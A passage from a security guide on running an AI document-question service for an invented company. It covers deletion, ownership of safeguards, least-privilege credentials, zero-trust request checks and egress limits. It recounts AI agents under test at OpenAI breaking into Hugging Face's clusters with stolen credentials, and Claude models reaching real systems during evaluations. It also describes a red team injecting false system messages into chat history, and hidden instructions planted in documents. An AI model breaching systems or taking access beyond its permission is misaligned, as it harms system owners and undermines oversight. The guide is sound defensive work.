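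Poor records cause the most trouble during deletion. When a customer leaves, the company must remove the customer's uploaded files, the passages in the retrieval database and the index entries, which are lists of numbers representing each passage's meaning. Many databases first mark an entry as deleted and only erase it during later maintenance, so an empty search result does not prove the data is gone. Copies may also remain in the processing queue, test datasets and backups.

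For backups, the company can encrypt each customer's data with a separate key and destroy the key when the customer leaves. NSA and its partners list this method, cryptographic erasure, among the ways to clear a drive before reuse. It works only on copies still encrypted with that key, so the engineer's exported file of customer questions would survive. To find such copies, the company should also delete its fictitious customer from time to time, then search its systems for the made-up phrase from that customer's documents.

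Fine-tuning creates a copy that neither method can reach. A model can memorise parts of its training data, and deleting the dataset does not remove them from the weights. Google warns that a developer may have to retrain or retire a model trained on data it had no permission to use. The simplest policy for the invented company is not to fine-tune on customer documents. If it does so with a customer's consent, it should train a separate model for that customer, which it can delete when the customer leaves.

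### A responsibility table for the example service

There is no standard division of these tasks. *SecMLOps* (2026) describes security duties for data scientists, data engineers, software engineers and other roles, which helps in writing job descriptions. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) includes a matrix of people and life-cycle stages but leaves the levels of responsibility blank because they may differ between systems.

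The table below is for the invented company, which has AI engineers, a security team and a platform team that runs the shared storage, databases and logging.

| Safeguard | Who builds it | Who checks it | Who answers for it | Who may grant an exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label every passage with its customer | AI engineers | Security team | Head of AI engineering | Nobody |
| Remove secrets from logs | Platform team | Security team | Head of platform | Head of security |
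| Delete data when its retention period ends | Platform team | Security team | Head of platform | Company lawyer |
| Delete a departing customer's data from copies and indexes | AI engineers, platform team | Security team | Head of AI engineering | Company lawyer |
| Record the source of fine-tuning and evaluation data | AI engineers | Company lawyer | Head of AI engineering | Head of security |
| Keep real customer data out of tests | AI engineers | Security team | Head of AI engineering | Head of security |
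| Limit links that share files outside the company | Platform team | Security team | Head of platform | Head of security |
| Scan for leaked credentials and open data stores | Security team | Platform team | Head of security | Chief executive |

The people who build a safeguard never check it themselves, and nobody can approve an exception to a safeguard they are responsible for. The chief executive appears in the last row because the head of security should not be able to approve, for example, their own team's request to stop scanning some storage accounts because the warnings are a nuisance. The lawyer handles exceptions to deletion because they are usually needed to meet a legal duty to preserve evidence.

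Each safeguard has one person who answers for it, even when two teams build it. When data has to be deleted, for example, the platform team can erase the files and backups, but only the AI engineers know which indexes and test sets they built from those files, so the head of AI engineering has to make sure that all of them are deleted.

An exception needs a reason, a limit and an end date. Suppose the AI engineers cannot reproduce a fault with invented questions and ask to use 500 real ones. The head of security might allow 50, from customers whose contracts permit it, in a managed folder that is automatically deleted after two weeks. The engineers can investigate the fault, and the security team knows the file exists. If engineers keep making the same request, the rule is probably wrong or the invented test data isn't good enough.

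The platform team's limits would have prevented the Microsoft link, because they rule out links to a whole storage account and links that last 30 years. If those limits had failed, the scan might have found the link, and the platform team would have checked any decision to dismiss the warning. The scan and the rule on secrets in logs would have covered DeepSeek's database.

### Three ways to organise the teams

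The table shows which team does each task, but not where to place the security specialists. They can work in a central team that reviews everyone's plans or join the AI teams. Alternatively, a platform team can build safeguards into the engineers' tools, so that most tasks need no review.

A central security team can apply the same rules everywhere and notice patterns that no single AI team would see. Its reviewers don't depend on the AI team's manager for promotion, which makes it easier for them to reject changes. When this arrangement fails, it is usually because reviews pile up. If the AI engineers make 40 changes a week to how data moves and each review takes two hours, the reviews would occupy two people full-time. Engineers under pressure then start describing changes as minor or copying data to places the reviewers don't look.

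A security engineer inside the AI team can influence a design before it becomes hard to change. If they are present when the team decides what to log, they can ask why it needs the full text of every question. They also learn the data well enough to recognise when a real problem has been wrongly dismissed as a false positive. But they may gradually adopt the team's priorities, or become another compliance champion with many duties and no power to refuse. It helps if they still report to the head of security and can raise disagreements there without the AI team manager's permission.

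Self-service controls make the safe option easy to choose. An engineer who needs test data can press a button and get a masked dataset in a folder with an end date, without waiting for anyone. This scales far better than review, but a mistake in the tool, or a setting that allows too much, affects everyone who uses it. The SAS token was also a self-service feature, and it let a user share an entire account for decades without an administrator's knowledge. Microsoft advised customers to limit such links to an hour or less, but users could still choose an expiry date in 2051. Wiz recommended another kind of Azure link, which expires after seven days at most and is tied to the identity of the person who created it.

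For a company with 200 customers and one main service, I expect self-service controls to handle most routine work, with a small central team checking the controls and investigating warnings. A security engineer could join the AI team whenever it builds something that moves data in a new way. This is a judgement based on how each arrangement tends to fail, because the studies above do not compare how many exposures occur under each one.

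### Should one person answer for all of it?

In 2024, NSA and its partners recommended making one person accountable for both AI security and general security. The case for this is that an attack can cross departments. An intruder with a stolen laptop password can get into the build pipeline and from there reach the model. If AI security and general security had separate chiefs, each could reasonably assume that the other was watching that route.

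Later official documents mostly support this approach. The preliminary draft of NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025) recommends including AI risk in an organisation's existing risk management and making a human responsible for an AI system's actions. The OCC (2026), which regulates US national banks, tells its examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. Both documents discourage a separate structure for AI, though neither requires a single accountable person.

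Companies do not seem to have settled on one arrangement. In a survey of 300 IT and security professionals, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Governance Maturity Is Strongest Predictor of AI Readiness and Responsible Innovation* (2025) found that security teams led AI protection in 53% of organisations. A survey by Acuvity AI, which Security Magazine reported, put chief information officers first, at 29%, and chief information security officers fourth, at 14.5%. The two results may be compatible, since a security team can lead the daily work while another executive is accountable for it. Google paid for the first survey and helped write its questions. Neither survey shows which arrangement works better.

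Deloitte suggests instead that a head of security might own fewer AI risks and make sure that each has the right owner. This is partly right, because a head of security cannot judge whether a fine-tuning dataset is accurate and shouldn't have to. Under the 2024 guidance, organisations should also identify each participant's role and how they will answer for it, especially when different groups manage the IT environment and the AI system. The invented company can follow both pieces of advice by giving each safeguard its own owner and making the head of security answer to the chief executive for all the safeguards in the table.

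It is less clear whether this would have prevented the two exposures. It might well have helped at DeepSeek, because someone responsible for every database reachable from the internet would have had a strong reason to look for open ones, and Wiz found this one within minutes. It would probably have helped Microsoft less. Microsoft already scanned all its public repositories, and the scan found the link. The mistake was in the decision about that finding, which a more senior person would probably never have seen.

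The advice can also backfire if the accountable person has no authority. A head of security who cannot see the AI team's storage accounts, or delay a release while someone closes one, will be blamed for other people's decisions. One with enough authority may refuse every exception, because a break-in would end their career and a late product would not, so the AI team needs a way to appeal to the chief executive. IANS Research's *The CISO's Expanding AI Mandate* (2026) reports that half of organisations have a committee for AI governance. A committee can bring lawyers and engineers into the same discussion, but a named person must still be responsible for responding when a customer's documents appear online.

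### What the cloud provider and the customer each have to do

Some safeguards depend on other companies. Cloud providers usually share responsibility for security with their customers. The provider protects the buildings, the hardware and the software that separates one customer's machines from another's, while the customer decides what to store, who can access it and how long to keep it. The invented company is therefore responsible for most of the settings in its table, even though it owns none of the machines.

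The Microsoft exposure complicates this division because Microsoft was both the provider and the customer. Microsoft said there was no vulnerability in Azure Storage or the SAS feature and that its researcher had created a link with too much access. Wiz put more of the blame on the feature, which had no upper limit on expiry dates and no central way to track the tokens. To cancel one token of this type, an administrator had to replace the key behind it, which also cancelled every other token made with that key. Both accounts can be right, since the customer chose a dangerous setting that the provider had made easy to choose and hard to notice. A company choosing a cloud provider should ask whether administrators can prohibit such settings, as well as whether users can avoid them.

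The invented company buys computing from a cloud provider, licenses a model from a developer and sells a service to 200 businesses, which control what their own employees upload. If it called a model hosted by another company instead of running its own copy, the host would also receive the prompts and might store them. Some people interviewed for *Trust and Transparency in AI* were certain that accountability in such a chain ultimately lay with the AI provider, wherever its data and components came from, while others thought the number of companies involved made accountability less clear.

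*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, includes one participant's argument that the main privacy and security duty should fall on the deployer, the organisation that puts an AI system into use. The deployer decides what the system is for and is the only party with a direct, continuing relationship with users and their data. That is a good reason for the invented company to answer first when a customer's lease leaks, but a weaker one for blaming it for a fault hidden in a model it could not inspect. NIST had not settled the matter by November 2026, when its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) listed clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as future work.

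Until someone settles how to divide responsibility, buyers and suppliers have to set most of it by contract. NSA and its partners recommend requiring the main developer of an AI system to supply the system's threat model. In 2025 they added that a buyer should strongly consider asking for formal certification that a supplier's datasets or models are free of data known to be compromised. A supplier that never checked for compromised data could honestly sign such a certificate, so the buyer should also ask what the supplier checked and when. National Law Review's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft of Cyber AI Profile* (2026) notes that NIST's draft also recommends including important suppliers in incident response plans.

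The company also has to compare what it promises customers with what its suppliers promise it. Suppose it agrees to erase a departing customer's data within 30 days, but its cloud provider keeps deleted storage recoverable for 90. Deleting the data will not meet that deadline, but the company can still meet it if the data was encrypted with a key that only the company controls and someone destroys every copy of that key within the 30 days.

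## Giving people, services and agents only the access they need

The invented service has other credentials besides encryption keys, and the company has to decide who and what may hold each credential, what it gives access to and how long it works. A break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how much can depend on those decisions.

### The Hugging Face breach

Between 9 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into part of the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) traces the intrusion to a compromised worker that processed datasets, a job similar to that of the document workers in the invented service. From there, the agents obtained cloud and cluster credentials with wider access, and over a weekend they moved into several internal clusters.

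Two weaknesses in how the company handled credentials made this much easier. According to Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents*, a single stored object contained 136 keys, so anything that could read the object could get all of them. One internal service also used the same credential on several clusters, with full administrator rights, which noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* attributes to a setup error. An intruder with credentials like these needs few steps. Delinea's *Every credential was a read* counts about 17,600 recorded actions in the whole campaign, only 271 of them in the phases that reached the internal systems.

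*Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reported that most of the agents' actions failed. Some failed because of permission limits. Delinea's list of these includes every attempt to change cloud resources and 84 operations on the credential store and cluster keys. The agents sent their destructive cloud requests only as dry runs, which test a request without carrying it out, but the same rule would have refused real requests. They never reached the main production database, which accepted connections only over a private link from approved addresses.

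Delinea concludes that access limits held only where someone had carefully set them. Delinea sells access-management software, and most of the details come from Hugging Face's own reconstruction, but the comparison between places with and without such limits is still unusually fair because both faced the same attacker in the same week. The limits also worked without anyone watching. Hugging Face's monitoring had connected the warning signs, but it did not rate the alert serious enough to page the on-call staff promptly.

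Hugging Face closed the flaws in its dataset processing, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It also introduced stricter rules about which programs its clusters will start, and changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week. Delinea describes a second round of fixes:

- Hugging Face replaced all the credentials its infrastructure used, even on clusters the agents had never entered.
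- It gave workload identities to programs that did not yet have them.
- It shut down the internal service with the shared credential and began rebuilding it.
- It wiped and rebuilt a core cluster as a precaution.
- It promised tighter limits on where tokens can be used, and tools to flag any that appear in unexpected places.

SANS, a security training organisation, says roughly a third of the infrastructure was rebuilt, and reports that Hugging Face said the agents took no user data. Broad credentials probably made the clean-up larger than the break-in required. When one credential gives access to many systems, a company cannot easily prove which of them an intruder left alone, so it has to replace them all.

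After a 2024 incident, Hugging Face planned to phase out its older read-and-write tokens in favour of ones with narrower permissions, according to Techzine. In an earlier account, Hugging Face also described moving to a central secrets manager with standard procedures for replacing keys. Central storage makes keys easier to find and replace, but it doesn't limit how many one program can read.

### Comparing what each identity can do with what it does

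The invented company can look for similar weaknesses before launch. It starts by listing every identity, including employees, contractors, AI agents, and programs such as the gateway and the build pipeline. Kaspersky warns that excessive access is most common among servers and applications, which are easy to forget because they don't join or leave the company as employees do.

Agents are easy to miss too, because an engineer can start one under their own account. No one can then tell from the logs whether the engineer or the agent deleted a file, so each agent needs its own identity. After the breach, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) told security leaders to start their inventories with agents that can run code, hold credentials, remember earlier work or reach the internet. SANS adds that each agent should have a named human owner and the company should decide in advance who has the authority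 to shut it down.

The company lists everything each identity can do. The list has to include access through groups and through any other credentials the identity can obtain. Ping Identity's *What the First AI Agent Hack Showed Us About Identity Security* argues that the identities a workload can reach now define its practical boundary as much as its container or network does. For example, a document worker that can read one harmless-looking settings file effectively has every password in that file.

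The company then runs the service with test traffic for 30 days and records which permissions each identity uses. Suppose the document worker has 40 permissions and uses seven. Some of the other 33 may be needed for rare tasks, and a task that happens once every 90 days has only a one in three chance of falling within the trial. The team should therefore carry out the rare tasks on purpose, such as restoring a backup, deleting a departing customer's data and returning to an earlier release. If those tasks need two more permissions, the team can remove the other 31.

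A program can use a permission without needing it. The worker might list all 200 customers' files each time it starts because a developer found that easier than asking for one. Only someone who knows the code is likely to notice, so an engineer should review the seven permissions as well as the 31.

Removing access is safer in two stages. For the first week, the system allows every request but records the ones that the new rules would refuse. Once the engineers have explained or fixed those, the company enforces the rules. It should repeat this check every few months, because people tend to add permissions when something breaks and rarely remove them afterwards.

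### Replacing keys that never expire

Even a narrow permission is risky if it comes with a standing key, which works until somebody cancels it. Tailscale, whose private-network software Hugging Face used, says long-lived keys remain the norm. The agents stole a reusable Tailscale key and used it to add 181 devices to Hugging Face's internal network. Kaspersky recommends short-lived, single-use keys for adding devices.

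The document worker could get a short-lived credential for each job. When it takes a job from the queue, it sends the job number to a credential service, along with a signed statement from the cluster that proves which program it is. The service checks that the job exists and looks up which customer it belongs to. It then issues a credential that opens only that customer's files and expires after 15 minutes. A longer job requires a new credential. Since the worker never saves the credential to a file, nobody can leave it in a code repository by accident.

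A rough measure of the benefit is customer-hours, the number of customers whose files a stolen credential opens multiplied by the hours it works. A 30-day key lasts 720 hours. If it opens all 200 customers' files and someone steals it on the first day, the exposure is 200 × 720 = 144,000 customer-hours. For the 15-minute credential that opens one customer's files, the exposure is 1 × 0.25 = 0.25 customer-hours.

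| Credential lasts | Opens one customer's files | Opens all 200 customers' files |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 0.25 customer-hours | 50 customer-hours |
| 30 days | 720 customer-hours | 144,000 customer-hours |

Customer-hours are a crude measure. For theft, the number of customers usually matters more than the number of hours, because the thief keeps the copied files after the credential expires. A 15-minute credential for every customer counts as only 50 customer-hours, while a 30-day key for one customer counts as 720, but a thief who can copy all the files in ten minutes would do far more harm with the 15-minute credential.

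The measure also doesn't account for how sensitive the files are, whether the thief can change them as well as read them, how quickly anyone would notice, or whether the credential leads to others. The last of these was the main problem at Hugging Face. The measure is also based on the theft of a single credential, but an intruder who stays on the worker can collect each new one as it arrives. If the worker handles four customers an hour, the intruder could collect 96 credentials in a day and copy files from as many as 96 customers, though the total would be only 24 customer-hours.

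Some older systems accept only permanent passwords. Tailscale suggests two ways to keep those passwords away from ordinary programs. A vault can hold the permanent password and issue temporary credentials based on it, or a proxy can add the password to each request so the program never has it. Tailscale sells a proxy of this kind. With either arrangement, the permanent password still exists, but in one guarded place instead of on every worker.

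The systems that issue temporary credentials then become more valuable to an attacker. For example, anyone who copied the key the gateway uses to sign its notes could write a valid note for any customer. The Hugging Face agents obtained a signing key of this general kind. Delinea recommends that programs use a separate signing service instead of holding the key themselves. An intruder in the gateway could still request false notes, but only until the company removed the intruder, and the signing service would have a record of every note.

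### The metadata service

Rented cloud machines usually have a metadata service, an internal address where programs can look up details about the machine. It can also issue temporary credentials for whatever the machine has permission to do, so programs need no stored password. However, the permissions belong to the machine, so programs that share it may also share its permissions.

Suppose a document worker shares a machine with a backup program that has to read every customer's uploads. If the machine has that permission, the document worker can also request a credential with it from the metadata service. The company's limited 15-minute credential then makes no difference, because a compromised worker can get the broader one instead. The broader credential may also be short-lived, but the worker can keep requesting new ones.

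Microsoft's *Restricting cloud metadata API access* advises blocking the metadata service wherever programs do not need it, either with network rules for individual containers or with a setting from the cloud provider. According to noze, Hugging Face blocked it for all containers in the cluster only after the breach.

The company should give each program its own workload identity before blocking the metadata service, because programs that rely on the service could otherwise stop working. During the trial period, the company can see which programs still call the service and move them to workload identities. A few programs that manage the machine itself may need an exception.

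Cost can discourage least-privilege access. *Blocking Instance Metadata Service Access from Kubernetes Pods* (2025) recommends separate workload identities for production systems with several teams. Its author's own cluster still uses the machine's identity for one program, because the basic type of cluster does not support workload identities. That might be reasonable for one person's cluster, but a company holding 200 customers' contracts should pay for a cluster that supports them.

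### Roles and attributes

There are two common ways to write access rules. Role-based access control gives the same permissions to everyone or everything with a given job, such as "document worker" or "on-call engineer". Attribute-based access control bases decisions on facts about the requester, the data and the situation. NSA and its partners accept either for protecting models but prefer attribute-based control where feasible.

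A role-based rule might be "document workers may read uploads". An attribute-based version would be "a document worker may read an upload if the upload belongs to the same customer as the worker's current job, and the job is still open". To separate customers using roles alone, the company would need a role for each combination of customer and worker type. With 200 customers and two worker types, that would be 400 roles, plus two more for every new customer. The attribute-based rule would not change as customers were added.

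Attributes can also include where a request comes from. At Hugging Face, the agents used valid credentials from machines that should never have had them, and no control refused the requests for that reason. Kaspersky says alerts for such use are simple to set up and produce few false alarms. They would not catch an intruder who used a credential only on the machine it belonged to.

Attributes depend on accurate labels. If an uploaded contract has the wrong customer's label, the system will give it to the wrong customer and log the request as normal. A file with no label should be unreadable until someone labels it. Attributes also make it harder to work out later who could have read a particular contract on a given day. With roles, an investigator can check a list of members, but with attributes they have to know what every label and condition was at the time. The system should therefore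 save each access decision along with the labels and conditions behind it.

A mix of roles and attributes makes sense for the invented company. It has few kinds of employee, so roles can define what people may do in general. Attributes can then limit each request by customer, time and origin.

### Permissions for five identities

The table lists the resulting permissions. The agent in the last row is a planned feature. When a user asks about a lease, it will find the renewal date and suggest a calendar reminder.

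| Identity | May | May not | Access lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference worker | Load the model release it serves, fetch passages for the customer in the gateway's note, add log records | Change weights, read logs, open uploads | Startup for weights, one question for passages |
| Document worker | Read the file in its current job, write passages with the same customer's label | Read other customers' files, search the retrieval database, connect to the internet | One job, renewed every 15 minutes |
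| On-call engineer | See error counts, restart workers, return to the previous approved release | Read customers' text, copy weights, change access rules | One shift |
| Researcher | Question a test copy of the model, use invented documents, run experiments within a budget | Download weights, reach live customer data, change the live service | One project, with a review every three months |
| Tool-using agent | Search documents that the user may read, draft a reminder for the user to approve | Send data elsewhere, add tools, use another person's access | One task |

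The agent should have only the permissions that the user has and the task requires. If the user can read and delete 3,000 documents and the task is to find a date, the agent may search all 3,000 but delete none. A general account that can read every customer's files would be simpler to build, but it would remove the protection against hidden instructions in uploaded files.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) recommends treating every AI agent as a privileged insider with a bounded identity. Like an employee, an agent can do harm with access it is supposed to have. But it can work much faster, so the company should also limit how much it does, for example to 50 searches per task.

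The on-call engineer will sometimes need more access than the table allows. For example, uploads might start failing at 3 a.m. for a reason visible only in one customer's file. The company needs emergency access for these cases, which engineers often call "break-glass" access after the glass over a fire alarm. The engineer gives a reason and gets access to the affected system for one hour. This immediately alerts a second person and starts a record of each command, which someone other than the engineer reviews the next working day.

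Emergency access must not depend on the usual sign-in service, which may be what has failed. The company should test emergency access every month, because an engineer who finds that it doesn't work during an incident will look for another way in.

### Extra protection for the weights

NSA and its partners recommend isolating model weights aggressively, such as in a protected vault or a separate, highly restricted part of the network. In the invented service, the weights store would be in its own cloud account, with no internet connection and no shared administrator password. Only the inference workers and the release system could connect to the store.

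The agencies also recommend encrypting the weights and keeping the keys in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that can use a key without revealing it. These devices hold little data, so the weights stay in ordinary storage. The company encrypts the weights with one key, then has the device encrypt that key with a second key that never leaves the device. When an inference worker starts, it sends the encrypted key to the device, which checks the worker's identity and returns the decrypted key. The worker then uses that key to decrypt the weights.

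Someone who steals the storage drives or a backup gets nothing useful without the hardware device. NSA and its partners similarly advise storing the encrypted model and its key in separate locations for archived releases. But encryption in storage does not protect the copy of the model in a running worker's memory.

Some actions should require approval from two people. In the invented company, these are exporting the weights, replacing the approved release and changing who or what may read the weights store. A worker restarting at night should not need approval, because it only loads a release that two people have already approved.

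Requiring a second person to approve each export of the weights could make theft much less likely. Suppose ten engineers can each export the weights alone, and each has a 2% chance of losing control of their account in a given year. The chance that an attacker gets at least one account that year is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. If an export needs two of the ten engineers, the attacker must get at least two accounts, and the chance falls to about 1.6%. This assumes that the accounts fail independently, but a convincing phishing message to the whole team, or malicious code in a tool they all use, could compromise several at once.

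The second person also has to understand the request, so the approval screen should show which release is being exported, where it will go, why, and when the recipient must delete it. If the screen shows only "Export requested by Priya", a busy colleague will probably click yes. The two people need to use separate devices so that one infected laptop cannot both submit and approve a request.

The control plane can give a program any identity, including an inference worker's, so the company also needs two people to approve changes to workload identities. NSA and its partners recommend separating administrators from ordinary users and requiring multifactor authentication and dedicated workstations for administrative work. An engineer would then use one computer for email and another for the control plane, which makes it harder for a malicious attachment to reach the weights.

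### When tight permissions slow the work

Researchers can reasonably object that they often don't know what access they will need until they have tried something, so a rule that suits a document worker, which does the same job all day, may suit them badly. If 12 researchers each ask for extra access twice a week and wait three hours each time, they wait a total of 72 hours a week, nearly the working time of two people. They can do other things while they wait, so the loss is smaller than that, but it is still enough to make people look for shortcuts.

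After the breach, Tailscale explained why few organisations use vaults that issue temporary credentials: "When security requires work, people don't do it." Its own software can tie a device's key to a chip inside the device, but Tailscale had to turn this feature off by default on Linux and Windows because it caused problems on some users' hardware.

Much of the delay comes from how a company grants access rather than how narrow the access is. If software can approve routine requests in five minutes, researchers would wait a total of two hours for the same 24 weekly requests instead of 72. The software could automatically approve a larger test machine or another set of invented documents for a week, while requests for live customer data or model weights would still go to a person. Researchers would have less standing access than under a loose system, but they could get most of what they needed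 within minutes.

The case for removing unused access has also become stronger. Kaspersky estimates that an AI agent could test 500 ways in where a human attacker might test five. An old permission that was safe because nobody would bother to find it may no longer be. The Cloud Security Alliance cautions that conventional controls remain necessary but are not enough against such agents, so the company should not expect narrow permissions to stop every attack and also has to check traffic between its services.

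When access rules are too tight, people usually find workarounds, such as sharing accounts. If one researcher's account is active for 20 hours a day, or signs in from two cities at once, colleagues are probably borrowing it because they cannot get access of their own. Taking the account away without fixing their access will only lead them to another workaround. The Hugging Face credential that several clusters shared had the same drawback as a borrowed account, because nobody could limit it to one cluster's needs or easily tell which cluster had used it.

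Repeatedly renewed exceptions are another sign. If the head of security has renewed the same two-week exception 12 times, the researcher has had the permission for almost six months without the review a normal permission would get. The company should either add the permission to the researcher's role or find out why the work still needs it.

Copied data is the most worrying sign because it bypasses the rules completely. If exports from a managed test folder double in the month after the company tightens access to it, researchers may be saving files while they still can. The company can check for this by comparing export counts before and after each rule change. It should also ask the researchers who made the copies what they were trying to do, because they will usually know which rule is blocking their work.

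## Designing a serving cloud that does not trust its own network

A narrow permission is useful only if something checks it each time a program makes a request. In the invented service, one question passes through several programs, and an intruder could control any of them. The company therefore needs to check permissions at each step, and to limit which programs can connect to each other and what can leave the network.

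### The lease question, check by check

The employee who wants to know when the warehouse lease ends has signed in with a password and a second proof of identity. The gateway verifies the signature and expiry time of the employee's sign-in token and confirms that the account belongs to a current customer. Then it replaces the token with its own signed note. The note lists the customer, the user, the request number and the services that may accept it, and it expires after 60 seconds. Without the list of services, a program that received the note for one purpose could use it for another.

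Next, the gateway and an inference worker authenticate each other. A browser usually checks a website's certificate without being asked for one in return, but here both sides present a certificate, a statement of identity signed by the company's own certificate authority. Each side also signs some data from that connection to prove that it holds the matching private key, so a thief who copies only the certificate cannot use it. Mutual authentication shows which program is at the other end, but not whether an intruder controls it, because a compromised worker still has a valid certificate and key.

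The worker now requests passages from the retrieval database. An enforcement program beside the database holds the request and sends its details to a policy service, which decides whether to allow it. The details include the worker's identity, the gateway's note, the software release the worker is running and the number of passages requested.

| Request to the retrieval database | Decision |
|---|---|
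| Inference worker with a current note asks for eight passages | Allow |
| Inference worker presents a note that expired two minutes ago | Refuse |
| Inference worker with a current note is running a release that the company withdrew yesterday | Refuse and replace the worker |
| Inference worker with a current note asks for 5,000 passages | Refuse and alert the on-call engineer |
| Document worker asks to search | Refuse, because it may only write |

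For an allowed request, the enforcement program takes the customer's name from the note and adds it to the search. It ignores any customer name the worker supplies, so a bug in the worker's code cannot extend the search to another company's contracts. It also applies the user's own permissions, since a customer may not want every employee to read every document. These protections hold only if all access to the database goes through the enforcement program.

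Finally, each program logs the request number, the decision and the version of the rules behind it. Because the number is the same in every log, the company can check that every database search matches a question at the gateway, as it should. A search with a valid note but no matching question suggests that someone has stolen the gateway's signing key, a theft the other checks would miss. The comparison is easier if the logs are in one place, and *5 lessons from red teaming AI applications* (Daniels and Muneer, 2026) recommends sending application and infrastructure logs to a central monitoring system.

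### Network segments and admission rules

By default, any container in a Kubernetes cluster can open a connection to any other. The invented service has seven kinds of component: the gateway, inference workers, upload queue, document workers, retrieval database, weights store and log store. Counting each direction separately, there are 7 × 6 = 42 possible connections between them, but the service needs only ten. The gateway connects to the inference workers and the upload queue. The inference workers connect to the retrieval database and the weights store, and the document workers connect to the upload queue and the retrieval database. The gateway, the retrieval database and both kinds of worker also write to the log store. Network segmentation means blocking all connections except these ten and the ones to the identity and policy services.

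Network segmentation is compatible with zero trust. Zero trust only rules out treating a network location as sufficient proof, so a company can require the right location in addition to the right identity. The AI developer Anthropic said in February 2026 that it rejects operations on sensitive resources from outside approved network locations, even if the credentials are valid. Segmentation also protects software that has no authentication of its own, such as Ray's dashboard. It does little against an intruder inside an inference worker, who can use all the connections that the worker legitimately has.

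An intruder with access to the control plane might instead start a new container with more power than any existing one. Containers on the same machine share an operating system, and the separation between them depends partly on settings chosen by whoever starts them. A "privileged" container has almost complete control of the machine, including the other containers on it. Admission rules prevent this by making the cluster compare each new container with a policy before starting it. The invented company's cluster should:

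- refuse privileged containers and containers that run as the system administrator;
- refuse containers that open the machine's own files or use its network directly;
- accept only software that the build pipeline has signed;
- let each program request only its own workload identity.

Kubernetes includes a ready-made "restricted" policy that covers the first two rules. The company has to add the others.

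Inference workers make the rules harder to follow because they need access to accelerator chips, and privileged mode is a quick way to provide it. A device plugin is better because it gives a container the accelerator without opening up the rest of the machine. Some monitoring software needs wider access, so the company will need a short list of exceptions, each with an owner.

The cluster applies admission rules only when it receives a request to create or change a container. Containers that were already running keep their old settings until someone replaces them, and the rules do not detect an intruder who later takes over a permitted container. The invented company also has to decide whether the cluster should start containers when the policy checker fails. Starting all of them would give an intruder a reason to crash the checker. If the cluster starts none, a worker that stops overnight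 will stay down until an engineer fixes the checker. The company can accept that second problem because its seven other workers can keep running.

### Hostile text in a valid request

The checks so far establish who is making a request but don't examine its text. A language model receives the operator's instructions, the user's question and the retrieved passages as a single stream of text, and it can't reliably tell which parts to follow. Anyone who can write some of that text may be able to influence the answer.

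Users write the prompts, and a user with a valid account may be malicious or may paste in an email without reading it closely. Retrieved documents can also contain text written by outsiders, though they look safer because they come from the customer's own files. The landlord probably wrote a customer's lease, for example. If the lease contained hidden instructions, it would still pass every identity check because it belongs to the customer.

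Since the model's output depends on all this text, other programs should treat it as untrusted input. If an answer links to an image on an outside website and the customer's browser loads it automatically, the link's address could carry part of a confidential document to whoever runs that website. This connection would bypass the company's network controls because it starts on the customer's laptop. The web page should load nothing from outside addresses that appear in an answer. When the model proposes an action, such as creating a reminder, the program that carries it out must independently check the user's permission.

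Chat history is easy to trust by mistake because it looks like the company's own record. A model doesn't retain earlier requests, so the application has to send it the previous conversation each time. Some applications keep that conversation in the user's browser and accept whatever the browser sends back.

A red team from Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, tested a banking chatbot that did this. According to Daniels and Muneer, who work at Mandiant, the team intercepted the history on its way back to the server and inserted false "system" messages, which normally contain the operator's instructions. The model accepted them, which let the team make unauthorised changes to accounts. The test took place before the bank launched the chatbot, in time to fix the problem.

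Daniels and Muneer advise developers to drop any system message that comes from the user interface, and to sign the history with a method such as HMAC (hash-based message authentication code). After each answer, the server combines the conversation with a secret key to calculate a short tag:

tag = HMAC(key, user + conversation number + turn number + text)

The browser stores the tag with the conversation and sends both back with the next question. The server recalculates the tag and rejects the conversation if the two tags differ. Changing even one character of the conversation changes the tag, and nobody can feasibly calculate the new tag without the key.

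A matching tag proves that a program with the key signed this text and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't prove that the text is true or harmless. If a user pasted in hidden instructions on the first turn, the server signed them with the rest. The tag also doesn't show that the history is the latest version. A user could return yesterday's copy, with its valid tag, to remove a later message in which the service withdrew a permission. To prevent that, the server has to store the number of the latest turn. It must also keep the key away from other programs, because anyone who can check an HMAC tag can also create one.

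If the server already stores a number for each conversation, the company could also store the whole conversation and let the browser send only its number. That leaves nothing for the user to edit, but it creates another copy of confidential text to protect and delete. Neither method would have been enough for the bank. Its account system should have refused the changes because the user had no right to make them, regardless of what the model had read.

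### Limits on what can leave

Egress control makes it harder for an intruder in an inference worker to send out the weights and customer text in the worker's memory.

The simplest way to restrict outbound connections is a destination allowlist, which names the outside addresses that each program may contact. The inference and document workers don't need the internet, so their lists are empty. The gateway replies to customers, but it needs to start connections only to the services that verify their sign-ins. The build pipeline can get outside software libraries from an internal copy that the company updates separately.

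An allowlist can fail if an entry is too broad. If a program may contact a cloud provider's storage service, an intruder might use that access to send data to their own account with the same provider. The rule therefore has to specify the company's accounts as well as the provider. Anthropic uses a similar control to prevent anyone from writing model weights to cloud storage outside its security perimeter. An intruder can also hide small amounts of data in the names they look up, so the company's lookup service should answer only for approved names.

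Traffic that has to leave the network should go through a monitored outbound gateway, which records how much each program sends and where. The gateway may not be able to read encrypted content, but the amount sent is often informative. For example, if the build pipeline normally sends 5 megabytes a day and suddenly sends 2 gigabytes, someone should investigate.

The company should test its outbound rules by trying to break them from inside, because a mistake may have no visible effect until something exploits it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concerns three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations. The models ran without their usual cyber safeguards, and they reached the internet because another company had misconfigured the test environment.

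Even a strict allowlist has to let answers reach customers. The harvesting program that InferD recorded was designed to hide stolen keys in an ordinary-looking reply. The company can limit how much data could leak this way by restricting how much its answers carry.

### How long it takes to copy a terabyte

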